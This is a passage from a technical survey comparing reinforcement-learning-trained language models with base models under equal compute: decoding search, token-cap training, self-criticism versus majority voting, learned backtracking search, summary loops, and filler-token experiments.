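
An answer of 679 tokens therefore takes about 6,000 tokens to generate, plus several hundred more for the first drafts of the blocks, which the estimate excludes. The trained model scored nearly four points higher with about a ninth of the tokens. With the same number of tokens, it could have answered every question about nine times and taken a vote among the answers.

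Karan and Du also estimate that their method, power sampling, takes about as much computation on a set of questions as one pass of reinforcement learning over the same number of questions with eight attempts at each. But power sampling must repeat that computation for every new set of questions.

The low-temperature result may be the most informative in the table, because sampling the base model at low temperature recovered 19 of the 29 points gained by training, with a single answer per problem. Lowering the temperature makes the model less random in the same way for every question, so about two-thirds of this trained model's advantage need not involve any skill in choosing computations for the problem at hand. Extra tokens can hardly account for the gain either, since the trained model's answers were only 12% longer than the base model's. These answers were far shorter than the thousands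 of tokens that R1 writes, so the proportions may differ for models that reason at length.

### Matching a trained model with 1 to 16 samples

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a systematic search. They define a decoding policy as any fixed way of turning a model's probabilities into answers. The simple policies draw independent samples with different settings, such as a lower temperature or a rule that excludes unlikely tokens. The more elaborate ones, including power sampling, build a tree of partial solutions or rewrite earlier text. Each policy had a budget of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples per problem.

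The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a purely pretrained model, and its SimpleRL-Zoo version on MATH-500. In the first comparison, both models used the same policy and the same number of samples, and pass@k was the score. Sun and colleagues then let the base model use a different policy and a different budget, and fitted a rule for the number of samples it needs to match the trained model:

$$N_{\text{base}} \approx \alpha\, N_{\text{trained}}^{\,\beta}.$$

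For this pair, α is 2.64 and β is 0.6. These values give the last row of the table.

| Samples from the trained model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, out of 24, with which the base model did at least as well on the same budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Samples that the base model needs under the fitted rule | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

With up to four samples, the trained model won under every policy. Under the fitted rule, the two budgets become equal at about 11 samples, which is consistent with the base model winning under 13 of the 24 policies at 16 samples. The exponent below 1 means the base model gains more from each additional sample than the trained model does. A trained model that repeats the same few solutions gains less from additional attempts.

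The budgets count samples, not tokens, but this makes little difference for the simple policies. The 24 policies generated 123.8 million tokens from the base model and 122.1 million from the trained one, or about 640 per sample for both, so the trained model's advantage at small budgets does not come from longer answers.

The sample count leaves out most of the computation used by the elaborate policies, because producing one sample can involve a tree of discarded attempts. Eight runs of these policies took about 452 GPU-hours, while all 24 runs of the simple policies on the base model took 4.6, so an average elaborate run used nearly 300 times as many GPU-hours. The recorded token totals differ far less, so either they omit most of the discarded text or the search code used the hardware very inefficiently. A match that depends on tree search with a budget of four is therefore weak evidence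 of a match at equal compute.

The rule's fitted exponent was 1 on GPQA and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, so the base model's budget grows in proportion to the trained model's on both. On AIME the best exponent was 0, but 60 problems were too few to distinguish that from 0.6. Across all four benchmarks, the rule predicted the trained model's scores with an average error of 3.4 points. One of the study's simpler baselines did about equally well on the three benchmarks where both apply, so the formula is better treated as a description of these results than as a general law.

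Sun and colleagues interpret much of the gain from training as reaching, with fewer samples, results that the base model can already reach by searching. They call this interpretation "qualified internalized-search", but they do not claim that the trained model searches internally. They limit the conclusion to the training recipes and lengths they examined, citing the work on prolonged training.

### The same comparison with votes

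By this measure, a little sampling seems enough to replace training, since the base model needs fewer than three samples to match a single answer from the trained model. But pass@k again assumes a perfect checker, and with so few samples, nearly all of the gain depends on that checker. A majority vote over two samples, which needs no checker, is no more accurate than a single sample.

In four of the six model pairs that Sun and colleagues tested on MATH-500, no policy using majority voting brought the base model within five points of the trained model's best voting score, even with 16 samples. These pairs were three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B did get close, but the rule fitted to votes gives it 16 samples, the most the study allowed, whatever the trained model's budget.

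Training can raise the voting score by making an occasional correct answer the most common one, even on problems where pass@16 was already near 100%. Across all benchmarks, the voting scores were within reach in 19 of 23 model-test combinations, so the shortfall is specific to mathematics.

This result counts against the compute explanation, because voting needs no checker. It does not show that the trained models choose their steps better, since more reliable steps would raise the voting score too. The vote was also limited to 16 samples, and a larger one might have come closer.

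### Training under a token cap

The studies discussed so far mostly used short answers. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) examined models that already reason at length. Its main starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged about 27,000 tokens per AIME answer with a limit of 64,000. The experiment therefore measures what further reinforcement learning does to a reasoning model, not what first turns a pretrained model into one.

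Developers usually cap the length of answers during training, because long ones are expensive to generate. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a cap of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. An answer that had not finished at the cap earned no reward. They then tested the models on AIME with a range of caps and averaged the results over three training runs:

| Cap during the test | Starting model | Trained with a 4,000-token cap | Trained with an 8,000-token cap |
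|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |

The model trained with the 4,000-token cap led by 34.8 points at that length and trailed by 30.2 points at 64,000 tokens. Its answers averaged 5,000 tokens even when it was allowed far more. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, meaning that the cap becomes part of how the model behaves. They saw the same reversal on AIME with two other small models, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

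Testing only at 4,000 tokens would have suggested that training made the model much better at reasoning, while testing only at 64,000 would have suggested that it made the model much worse. Much of the gap at low token limits comes from unfinished answers, which count as wrong. Nearly all of the starting model's AIME answers hit the cap at 4,000 tokens, and 95% still did at 8,000.

To measure this effect, Zavidnyi and colleagues forced the starting model to answer at the cap. The table compares the results at about 4,000 tokens. The last column shows how much of the trained model's lead disappears once the starting model has to answer.

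| Test | Starting model | Starting model, forced to answer | Trained model | Part of the lead removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% | 25% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% | 56% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% | 89% |

On the science questions, nearly all of the trained model's advantage came from finishing on time. The starting model had usually thought enough to answer but had not stopped. On AIME, three-quarters of the lead remained when the starting model was forced to answer, so the trained model had also learned to get more done within 4,000 tokens. The figures may slightly understate this gain, because the starting model got a few extra tokens for its forced answer (1,024 on the programming test). The trained model got no such help, though it also reached the cap on some AIME problems.

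The trained model scored 48% on AIME using an average of about 5,000 tokens per problem. The starting model would need about 15,000 tokens for the same score, based on interpolation between its forced-answer results. Training cut the tokens needed to reach 48% to about a third, but the starting model can reach 78% with more tokens and the trained model cannot, at least with a single answer. Five of the trained model's answers use about as many tokens as one of the starting model's longest, so a vote over five would be a natural comparison at the high end of token use.

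To test whether the trained model had merely learned to stop too early, Zavidnyi and colleagues deleted its final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. With a 64,000-token limit, accuracy did not change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They infer that training compressed the reasoning itself and did not just teach the model to stop early.

The test is not decisive, because the four extensions added only about 2,600 tokens per AIME problem. That left the trained model below 8,000 tokens, while the starting model averaged 27,000. Continuing from a finished solution also encourages the model to confirm what it has written rather than look for another approach. This fixed rule did not restore the lost accuracy, but the model might still be able to use a long budget under a better rule.

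Other training runs show where the effect comes from. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced an answer from attempts still unfinished at the 8,000-token training cap, the loss at 64,000 tokens shrank to 1.6 points, but the gain at 8,000 also disappeared. Training on GSM8K, whose easier problems the model more often finishes in time, produced a smaller gain of 11.6 points and a smaller loss of 6.8. Imitation can cause the same kind of loss without reinforcement learning. A model trained on its own correct answers with the reasoning cut short lost 38.4 points at 64,000 tokens, while one trained on answers that had ended naturally gained 4.3.

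The trained model therefore stops at around 5,000 tokens because of how unfinished work was scored. Stopping there suits a short budget, but the model still does it when given a longer one. A learned policy can use computation well under its training conditions and badly outside them, so comparing the models at one budget cannot show which uses compute better.

### The same score at a higher cost

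If search raises a base model's score to that of a trained model, the base model could already produce enough correct answers, and a fixed procedure can find them. This does not show that training only makes the model use more compute. Let *B(C)* be the base model's score with compute *C*, and *R(C)* the trained model's. If the base model's score rises with compute, but it needs several times as much compute to reach *R(C)*, then *B(C)* must be lower than *R(C)*. So if search needs nine times the compute to match the trained model, training has improved the use of compute.

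The size of that improvement depends heavily on the checker. Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer than three samples to match one answer from its trained version when a perfect checker chose among them, but most of the other models could not match their trained versions by voting over 16 samples. A checker adds information that the trained model doesn't have when it answers. The fairest comparison therefore uses a search method that chooses its answer without a checker, such as voting or power sampling.

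Better use of compute is still a broader claim than the agency explanation, because a lower temperature or a fixed opening phrase can also raise accuracy per token, and both are the same for every problem. In Sun and colleagues' main test, the 24 policies included lower temperatures, which did not bring the base model level with the trained one at four samples or fewer. Training therefore did more than reduce randomness, but this test cannot show whether it led to better choices or more reliable steps.

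## Equal-cost experiments: prompted, imitated and reward-trained search

A developer can get a language model to direct its own computation by instructing it in the prompt, training it on written examples of a search, or rewarding it for right answers. Researchers have compared all three methods with repeated independent sampling, using roughly equal amounts of computation. If being free to choose the next step were valuable in itself, the model should beat independent sampling under each method.

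### Prompted self-criticism

Many methods for improving reasoning need no training. For example, a prompt can ask the model to criticise and rewrite its answer, or have several copies of it debate. Papers often compare such a method with a single chain of thought, even though it may make the model write five or ten times as much. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) challenged this practice in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. According to Mirzaei, who set out to test their claim statistically, they gave seven strategies the same limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens and found that plain majority voting often did best. But they used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error. Mirzaei estimates the margin for a sample of that size at 3 to 8 points either way, as large as many of the differences between methods.

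Mirzaei's own experiment, from July 2026, tested seven methods on three ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 school-level word problems from GSM8K and 150 questions from MATH-500. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, it judges its answer and, if it finds a mistake, writes down what may have gone wrong and tries again. A forced version of Reflexion skips the judgement and always retries three times. In best-of-8, the model samples eight answers and picks the best one itself. In debate, three copies of the model read one another's solutions, revise their own and then vote. Plan-and-Solve asks for a plan before the solution. The seventh method is ordinary chain of thought.

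To find what voting achieves at each method's cost, Mirzaei drew sixteen independent solutions to every question and calculated the accuracy and cost of votes over different numbers of them. For a method that writes *c* tokens per question, the matching accuracy lies on a straight line between the two nearest points:

$$V(c) = V_j + \frac{c - c_j}{c_{j+1} - c_j}\,\big(V_{j+1} - V_j\big),$$

where $V_j$ and $c_j$ are the accuracy and cost of the next cheaper vote, and $V_{j+1}$ and $c_{j+1}$ those of the next more expensive one. With Self-Refine, for example, the largest model wrote 2,627 tokens per MATH-500 question, which falls between the cost of four samples and six. Voting scores 73.0% at that cost, while Self-Refine scored 66.7%. Because voting's curve flattens as samples are added, the straight line runs slightly below it, which gives the other methods a small advantage.

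The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of voting with the same amount of computation, in percentage points. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7 | −5.1 | −3.6 | −6.3 |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −4.2 | −5.5 | −10.1 |
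| Best-of-8, model picks | −7.7 | −8.1 | −4.9 | −14.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse after a correction for testing several methods in each setting, and two of those results survived a stricter correction for all 36 tests. In the first three rows, where the model always inspects its own output, all 18 differences are negative, but Mirzaei chose that grouping only after seeing some of the results. The experiment could detect only differences of at least about five or six points, so smaller benefits remain possible.

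A limit of 1,024 tokens per call accounts for some of the losses. Long solutions to MATH-500 problems hit the limit before reaching an answer. This hurts methods that rely on one final solution more than voting, which needs only some of its samples to finish. For the largest model, Mirzaei repeated the comparison on the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method answered. Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 points above it, and Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5. These questions are easier than the full set, so it isn't clear which comparison is the right one.

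### Judging and counting the same eight samples

Self-Refine and voting differ in nearly everything the model writes. Comparing best-of-8 with voting is a much cleaner test, because both can use the same eight samples. Mirzaei kept the samples and changed only the last step, counting the answers instead of asking the model to choose one. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates the paper reports.

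| Model and test | Model picks | Majority vote | Questions only the model's pick got right | Questions only the vote got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 2 | 4 |

The two smaller models scored between 5 and 17 points lower when they judged the solutions themselves than when the answer was chosen by majority vote. The smallest model chose the first solution about three-quarters of the time. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero, mainly because it agreed with the majority more often. On MATH-500, it disagreed with the vote on 24 questions, compared with 55 for the smallest model. When only the vote or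 the model's choice was right, it was still usually the vote. But the largest model had only eleven such questions, too few to support much of a conclusion about models beyond that size.

Deciding mid-solution whether to backtrack takes the same kind of judgement. Mirzaei cites Fuxiang Zhang, Jiacheng Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that a model of about 7 billion parameters could beat majority voting after being trained to check its own answers. Without that training, a model of that size only matched majority voting, so the benefit seems to come from the training.

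### The run that never retried

Reflexion lets the model choose whether to use more computation on another attempt. The smallest model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions and never retried, so its favourable results in the table come from a single chain of thought per question. The 3-billion-parameter model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions.

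When Mirzaei forced three retries instead of letting the model decide whether to retry, the smallest model fell 5 and 9 points below voting. Reflexion had therefore looked good on this model because the model was not retrying. The final score does not show this, so a study that claims a method adapts its computation should also report how often the method's behavior changes between problems.

### Why successive attempts won elsewhere

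Sharma and Chopra reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their prompts resembled those of Self-Refine, telling the model to review its reasoning and look for gaps or errors, yet successive attempts nearly always beat independent ones.

The 4,096-token cap on each attempt is probably the main reason for the largest gaps. On the two AIME tests, successive attempts led by an average of 32 points for the two Qwen3 models and 9 points for the other three models. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the average lead was only 4.5 points. Drawing more independent samples did not help the larger Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, where it scored 43.3% with three and 40.0% with six or nine, as one would expect if many solutions needed more tokens than a single sample allowed.

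Two results in *Reasoning Cache* support this explanation. On another mathematics competition, a cap of 4,000 tokens cut off nearly half the attempts of a much smaller model from the same Qwen3 release, with 4 billion parameters, while a cap of 16,000 cut off almost none. With 16,000 tokens, this small model solved 46.0% of AIME 2025 in a single attempt. In Sharma and Chopra's experiment, a model with almost sixty times as many parameters solved 30.0% with six capped attempts and a vote. The two studies differ in other details, but the larger model probably wouldn't have done so much worse if it had had enough tokens to finish.

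The voting rule also helped the successive attempts. Sharma and Chopra tried several ways of weighting the answers from a sequence, including one that favours attempts in which the model was more certain of each token. In their main results, successive attempts beat independent samples in all 30 settings that used six or nine attempts. With a plain majority vote over the same sequences, successive attempts won in 24 settings, tied in three and lost in three. AIME has 30 problems per year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

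Successive attempts may still have some advantage. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, they led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every total budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The five models tested had at least 20 billion parameters and were newer than Mirzaei's, and some had already been trained for long reasoning. Such models may be better at finding their own mistakes. The two experiments differ in both the models and the cap, so they cannot show how much each contributed to the disagreement.

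### Imitating a search

Prompting relies on whatever search ability the model already has. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, taught search to small transformers that they trained from scratch on two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 96, 11, 78 and 22 can make 16, since 96 − 78 = 18, 22 ÷ 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16. The Sudoku grids started with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

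For each puzzle, the researchers trained a "backtracking" model on complete records of a depth-first search. In the CountDown example, the record runs through four dead ends before it tries 22 ÷ 11. They trained a "direct" model on the same solutions with the dead ends removed. Its answers are short, so it could make many independent attempts with the computation needed for one long search. The researchers compared the models at equal computation, measured in arithmetic operations and including the extra work attention requires as a chain gets longer.

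| | CountDown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the search | 3 steps | 50–60 cells |
| Problems solved by the search that the model copied | 57% | about 97% |
| Better at equal computation | Direct model | Backtracking model |

One reason for the split is the quality of the search. The backtracking model learned the weaknesses of the CountDown search along with its strengths, and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the search did. The direct model was not trained on that search order, and when it found a solution, it usually did so within ten attempts. Qin and colleagues also tried models with between 3 million and 144 million parameters. Larger backtracking models did no better on CountDown, because even a 17-million-parameter model was close to the limit set by its examples. On Sudoku, where the copied search solved nearly every board, larger models kept improving.

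Writing out every step also wasted computation. When Qin and colleagues left out the last step before each outcome in the CountDown records, the model learned to do that step without writing it down. It then solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original backtracking model. At equal computation, it performed about as well as the direct model. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but the direct model still performed better.

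Depth matters because a direct attempt must get every choice right the first time. If a model makes each choice correctly 95% of the time, it will get three choices in a row right in 86% of attempts, but 55 in only 6%. A model that can backtrack loses much less from a wrong choice. To test the effect of depth, the researchers joined two CountDown problems into one, and the direct model's lead shrank or disappeared. When they reduced the depth of Sudoku puzzles by filling in ten more cells, the 38-million-parameter backtracking model's lead shrank, though results for a smaller model were unclear. The changes in both leads fit the theorems on serial depth.

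A perfect checker chose among the direct model's attempts, which was an important advantage. Such a checker is realistic for puzzles, but when Qin and colleagues replaced it with a majority vote on CountDown, making many attempts worked hardly better than making one. CountDown problems often have several correct solutions, which split the vote. The direct model's win therefore depends on having a checker.

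### What rewards changed

Qin and colleagues then trained both CountDown models with GRPO on the same problems as before. The backtracking model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test problems, up from 51%. Before reinforcement learning, the direct model had reached about the same score with many attempts and a perfect checker.

This improvement must come partly from searching differently, because a model that carried out the copied search without error would have solved only about 57% of the problems. The model also reached few dead ends on some problems where the original search had reached many, and vice versa, which confirms that its search had changed. Of the experiments in this section, this one gives the most direct evidence that rewards can improve the choice of steps at equal length.

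Still, part of the improvement could come from a better general rule. The copied search abandoned a branch when the sum of the remaining numbers was too far from the target, which sometimes discarded the right solution. A model that stopped doing this would improve without adapting its choices any better to the problem, and a programmer could make the same change to the script.

The direct model responded differently to reinforcement learning. After training, it solved 82 of the 200 problems with a single attempt, but it could already solve all 82 within 64 attempts before training. Its attempts had also become so similar that making more of them solved few additional problems, much as in the comparisons of paired checkpoints. The same rewards improved the search of the model that could already backtrack, but taught the direct model to give its most successful solutions on the first attempt.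 Qin and colleagues ran this experiment only on CountDown, so it is unclear whether the difference would appear on Sudoku.

### One long process against sixteen votes

*Reasoning Cache* makes a similar comparison with a full-sized language model and far larger budgets. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, summarises the result in a paragraph or two and starts again with only the problem and the summary. Sixteen rounds have the same 256,000-token budget as sixteen independent attempts followed by a vote. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, one sixteen-round run scored clearly higher than the vote.

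The cap cannot explain this win, because the original model finishes more than 99% of its attempts within 16,000 tokens. The summaries add at most 12% to the budget, since each is limited to 2,048 tokens. Each round starts from a short text, so the computation needed for attention does not grow as it would in one chain of 256,000 tokens. The two sides therefore use about the same resources by most measures, but they differ in elapsed time.

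The original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, could use the loop without being trained to, but it had already learned to follow instructions and reason for thousands of tokens, so its result does not apply to a purely pretrained model. The script also sets the number of rounds and when each one ends, so the model chooses only what to do next with the summary. According to an automated classification, it most often checked earlier results and less often tried a new approach.

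Training made the same loop more effective. The table compares the original model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and another trained to reason from summaries. The loop ran for 12 rounds on the first two tests, both mathematics competitions, and for 16 on the others. FrontierScience consists of science problems written by experts.

| Model and procedure | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
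|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | 46.0% | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Original, loop | 59.4% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one attempt | 54.8% | 48.3% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, loop | 66.0% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Trained for the loop, loop | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |

On IMO-AnswerBench, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score by only 1.2 points but the loop's score by 7.1, apparently because the model had become better at building on earlier work. On AIME and HMMT, however, single attempts improved more than the loop did. Training specifically for the loop gave the highest score on all four tests, though its lead on science problems was under a point. Because the number of rounds is fixed, none of these gains can come from better decisions about when to stop.

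*Reasoning Cache* also tested problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 independent attempts. With sixteen runs of the loop and a budget of 256,000 tokens for each, the original model solved about 20% of them at least once, and the loop-trained model nearly 35%. Each run had sixteen rounds, making 256 rounds in all, so the total budget matches that of the earlier attempts if those had the usual 16,000-token cap. The comparison favours the loop somewhat, because it includes only problems on which independent sampling had already failed. A fresh set of 256 attempts would probably solve a few, but luck of that kind is unlikely to explain a score of 20%, let alone 35%.

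### A small model that directs a large one

In the loop, one model both decides what to do and does it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MMDynOpt-Agent*, split these jobs between two models that answer questions about images. An agent with 3 billion parameters reads the question and, in each round, either sends a new prompt to a model with 32 billion parameters or gives the final answer. Only the agent is trained. If its output has the required format and its answer is good enough, it receives the reward

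$$R = r_a\,(1 + \lambda\, r_b),$$

where $r_a$ measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, $r_b$ is higher when the agent uses fewer calls and tokens, and λ sets the weight of that saving. A cheap answer thus earns the full bonus only if it is also right.

On fifteen datasets from medicine, finance and general science, the trained agent was both more accurate and cheaper than the fixed procedures:

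| Method | Exact answers | Tokens processed by the large model per question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 59.5% | 2,773 |
| Majority voting | 52.1% | 11,124 |
| Tree search over partial solutions | 50.7% | 413,242 |
| Best-of-N | 50.0% | 17,017 |
| Self-correction | 48.1% | 22,707 |

These budgets are unequal, but the differences put the agent at a disadvantage, since it used a quarter as many tokens as voting. That count excludes the agent's own tokens. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the agent would have to process about 89,000 tokens of its own per question to bring its total computation up to voting's, far more than it is likely to need for a question and a few short replies.

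The agent was trained on examples from nine of the datasets, so it may also have learned how their answers are worded, which helps when only exact matches count. On the other six datasets, it still led voting by 61.6% to 53.3%. A method that searches for a single good prompt for each dataset scored 54.5% there, so a better fixed prompt does not seem to explain the whole lead. But the agent also adds a second model, whose own knowledge could contribute to the lead. Average costs cannot show whether the agent adjusts its effort to each question, since using the same number of rounds every time could give the same average.

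Liu and colleagues also tested the agent without reinforcement learning. On OmniMedVQA, a set of medical questions, the large model alone answered 68.0% correctly. The system scored 8.6% with the untrained agent directing it and 84.6% with the trained agent. Wrongly formatted answers may explain some of the untrained agent's low score, but the order is the same when partly matching answers get credit, with 77.3% for the large model alone, 27.2% with the untrained agent and 88.8% with the trained one.

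### The same freedom before and after training

The untrained agent could choose its prompts and stopping point as freely as the trained one, and the backtracking model in CountDown could explore the same branches before and after reinforcement learning. In both cases, the freedom to choose helped only after training had taught the model to use it. Mirzaei's small models could criticise and revise but had not been trained to, and they did worse than voting.

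The original Qwen3 model in *Reasoning Cache* is a partial exception, because its loop beat voting without any special training. But it already had more training in long reasoning than Mirzaei's models, and it was tested on olympiad problems, which leave more for later rounds to improve than school-level problems do. The same kind of training can also work on one task and fail on another, as imitation did on Sudoku and CountDown.

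None of these comparisons counts the computation used in training toward the trained model's total, and none includes a yoked control. The CountDown results show that rewards can change how a model searches and make that search more successful, but not how much of the gain comes from fitting the search to each problem. The gains in the larger language models are even harder to explain, because their individual steps may also have improved.

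## Adding tokens without choosing them

In the experiments described so far, the extra tokens always had content, so a gain could come from the added computation or from what the model wrote. Researchers can separate the two by inserting filler between the question and the answer. Filler is a meaningless string, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. It is the same for every question, so it contains no hint about the solution. But the network runs all its layers on every filler token, which takes about as much arithmetic as a token of reasoning. If extra computation were enough to raise accuracy, filler should raise it too.

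### Parallel work without serial depth

Filler tokens only add computation that runs in parallel. At each layer, a position can use what earlier positions computed at the layer below, so results move up through the network but never back down. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 94 layers, so its longest sequence of dependent steps is still 94 layers with 100 filler tokens. When the model writes 100 tokens of its own, each token goes back in at the bottom layer, so the sequence can be about 100 times as long.

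*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) relates this to the complexity class TC⁰. A transformer with filler stays within that class even if the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the question's length. If TC⁰ is as limited as usually assumed, no practical amount of filler lets the transformer solve the graph problems that a long chain of thought can solve. If filler doesn't help, that is therefore evidence against parallel computation as the source of the gain, but serial computation might still help even when it is badly chosen.

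### No benefit in 2023, then a trained one

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's chains of thought with dots on eight multiple-choice tests. They tried strings of dots up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought per question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any test and slightly lowered it on some. On seven of the tests, written reasoning changed accuracy by less than five points, so there was little gain for the dots to reproduce. The eighth test, a set of algebra word problems called AQuA, is more informative because written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The dots recovered none of that gain.

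Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can learn to use filler. They trained a small four-layer model on 3SUM, a problem in which the model is given groups of digits and must decide whether any three groups add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. This work is easy to divide among the filler dots. Each dot can add one pair of groups, the next layer can look for a third group that cancels the sum, and the answer position can check whether any dot found one. With twelve groups, the model with filler was always right. A model that had to answer immediately reached 66% accuracy, close to guessing, despite five times as many training steps.

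Learning to use filler was hard. Half of the training examples were written solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, and models trained on filler alone did no better than models without it. When Pfau and colleagues tried written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, the model failed to benefit from filler in eight of nine runs. A network cannot spread such a solution over a row of dots, because the computation at one dot cannot use the final result from another. According to the agency explanation, reasoning models react to earlier results, which filler largely rules out.

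### Gains in recent models

Large models released since then benefit from filler without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before the answer.

Repeating the question several times produced the same gain, and weaker models usually benefited more from repeats than from filler. Unlike filler, however, a repeat is meaningful text. A transformer processes each token using only the text up to that point, so it processes the start of a question without access to the end until the question is repeated.

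In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" Filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-step questions and from 5% to 7% on three-step questions. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround. Greenblatt estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the model's scores.

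On four-step questions, every model scored near chance, which fits the limit on serial depth. The number of steps is only part of the difficulty, because Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of these questions correctly when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem. Recalling each fact from memory apparently uses up much of the network's depth.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report the largest reliable gain. They gave DeepSeek V3 short systems of equations, such as *x* = 50 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, and asked for a value such as 2*y* − 29. Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. On three other tasks, which combined recalled facts with simple sums or spelling, it gained 3 to 18 percentage points. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model that they prevented from reasoning in writing, improved from 31% to 46% on the equations.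 Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the network uses the filler positions to work on the question.

Other models and tasks show smaller gains or none. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on two kinds of arithmetic, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on nested calculations and 10 on four-digit multiplication. But none of the seven open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points on the nested calculations, and GLM-5 lost 3 points on multiplication.

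Their largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, is unreliable. The model often reasoned openly despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those answers, which probably left them with easier problems. They could block such reasoning in Opus 4.5, and doing so lowered its accuracy with filler from 67% to about 57%.

A real gain from filler may not come from extra work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. The model's multiplication score still rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, compared with 60.9% without the block. Filler can also change how a model responds. Using a list of animal names as filler lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. Adding filler is therefore close to a pure test of computation,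 but the filler also acts as part of the prompt.

### Filler against written reasoning

The table compares filler with written reasoning on the same kinds of task. The task in the second row is a variant of 3SUM that asks for pairs instead of triples and disguises the digits until the end of the question. The filler for this task repeats the question with dots in between.

| Model and test | Immediate answer | Filler | Written reasoning |
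|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant model of 2023, AQuA | 28% | no gain | 43% |
| Small model trained to use filler, pair sums | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45% | 51% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4, two-step questions | 17% | 31% | over 95% (Opus 4.5) |

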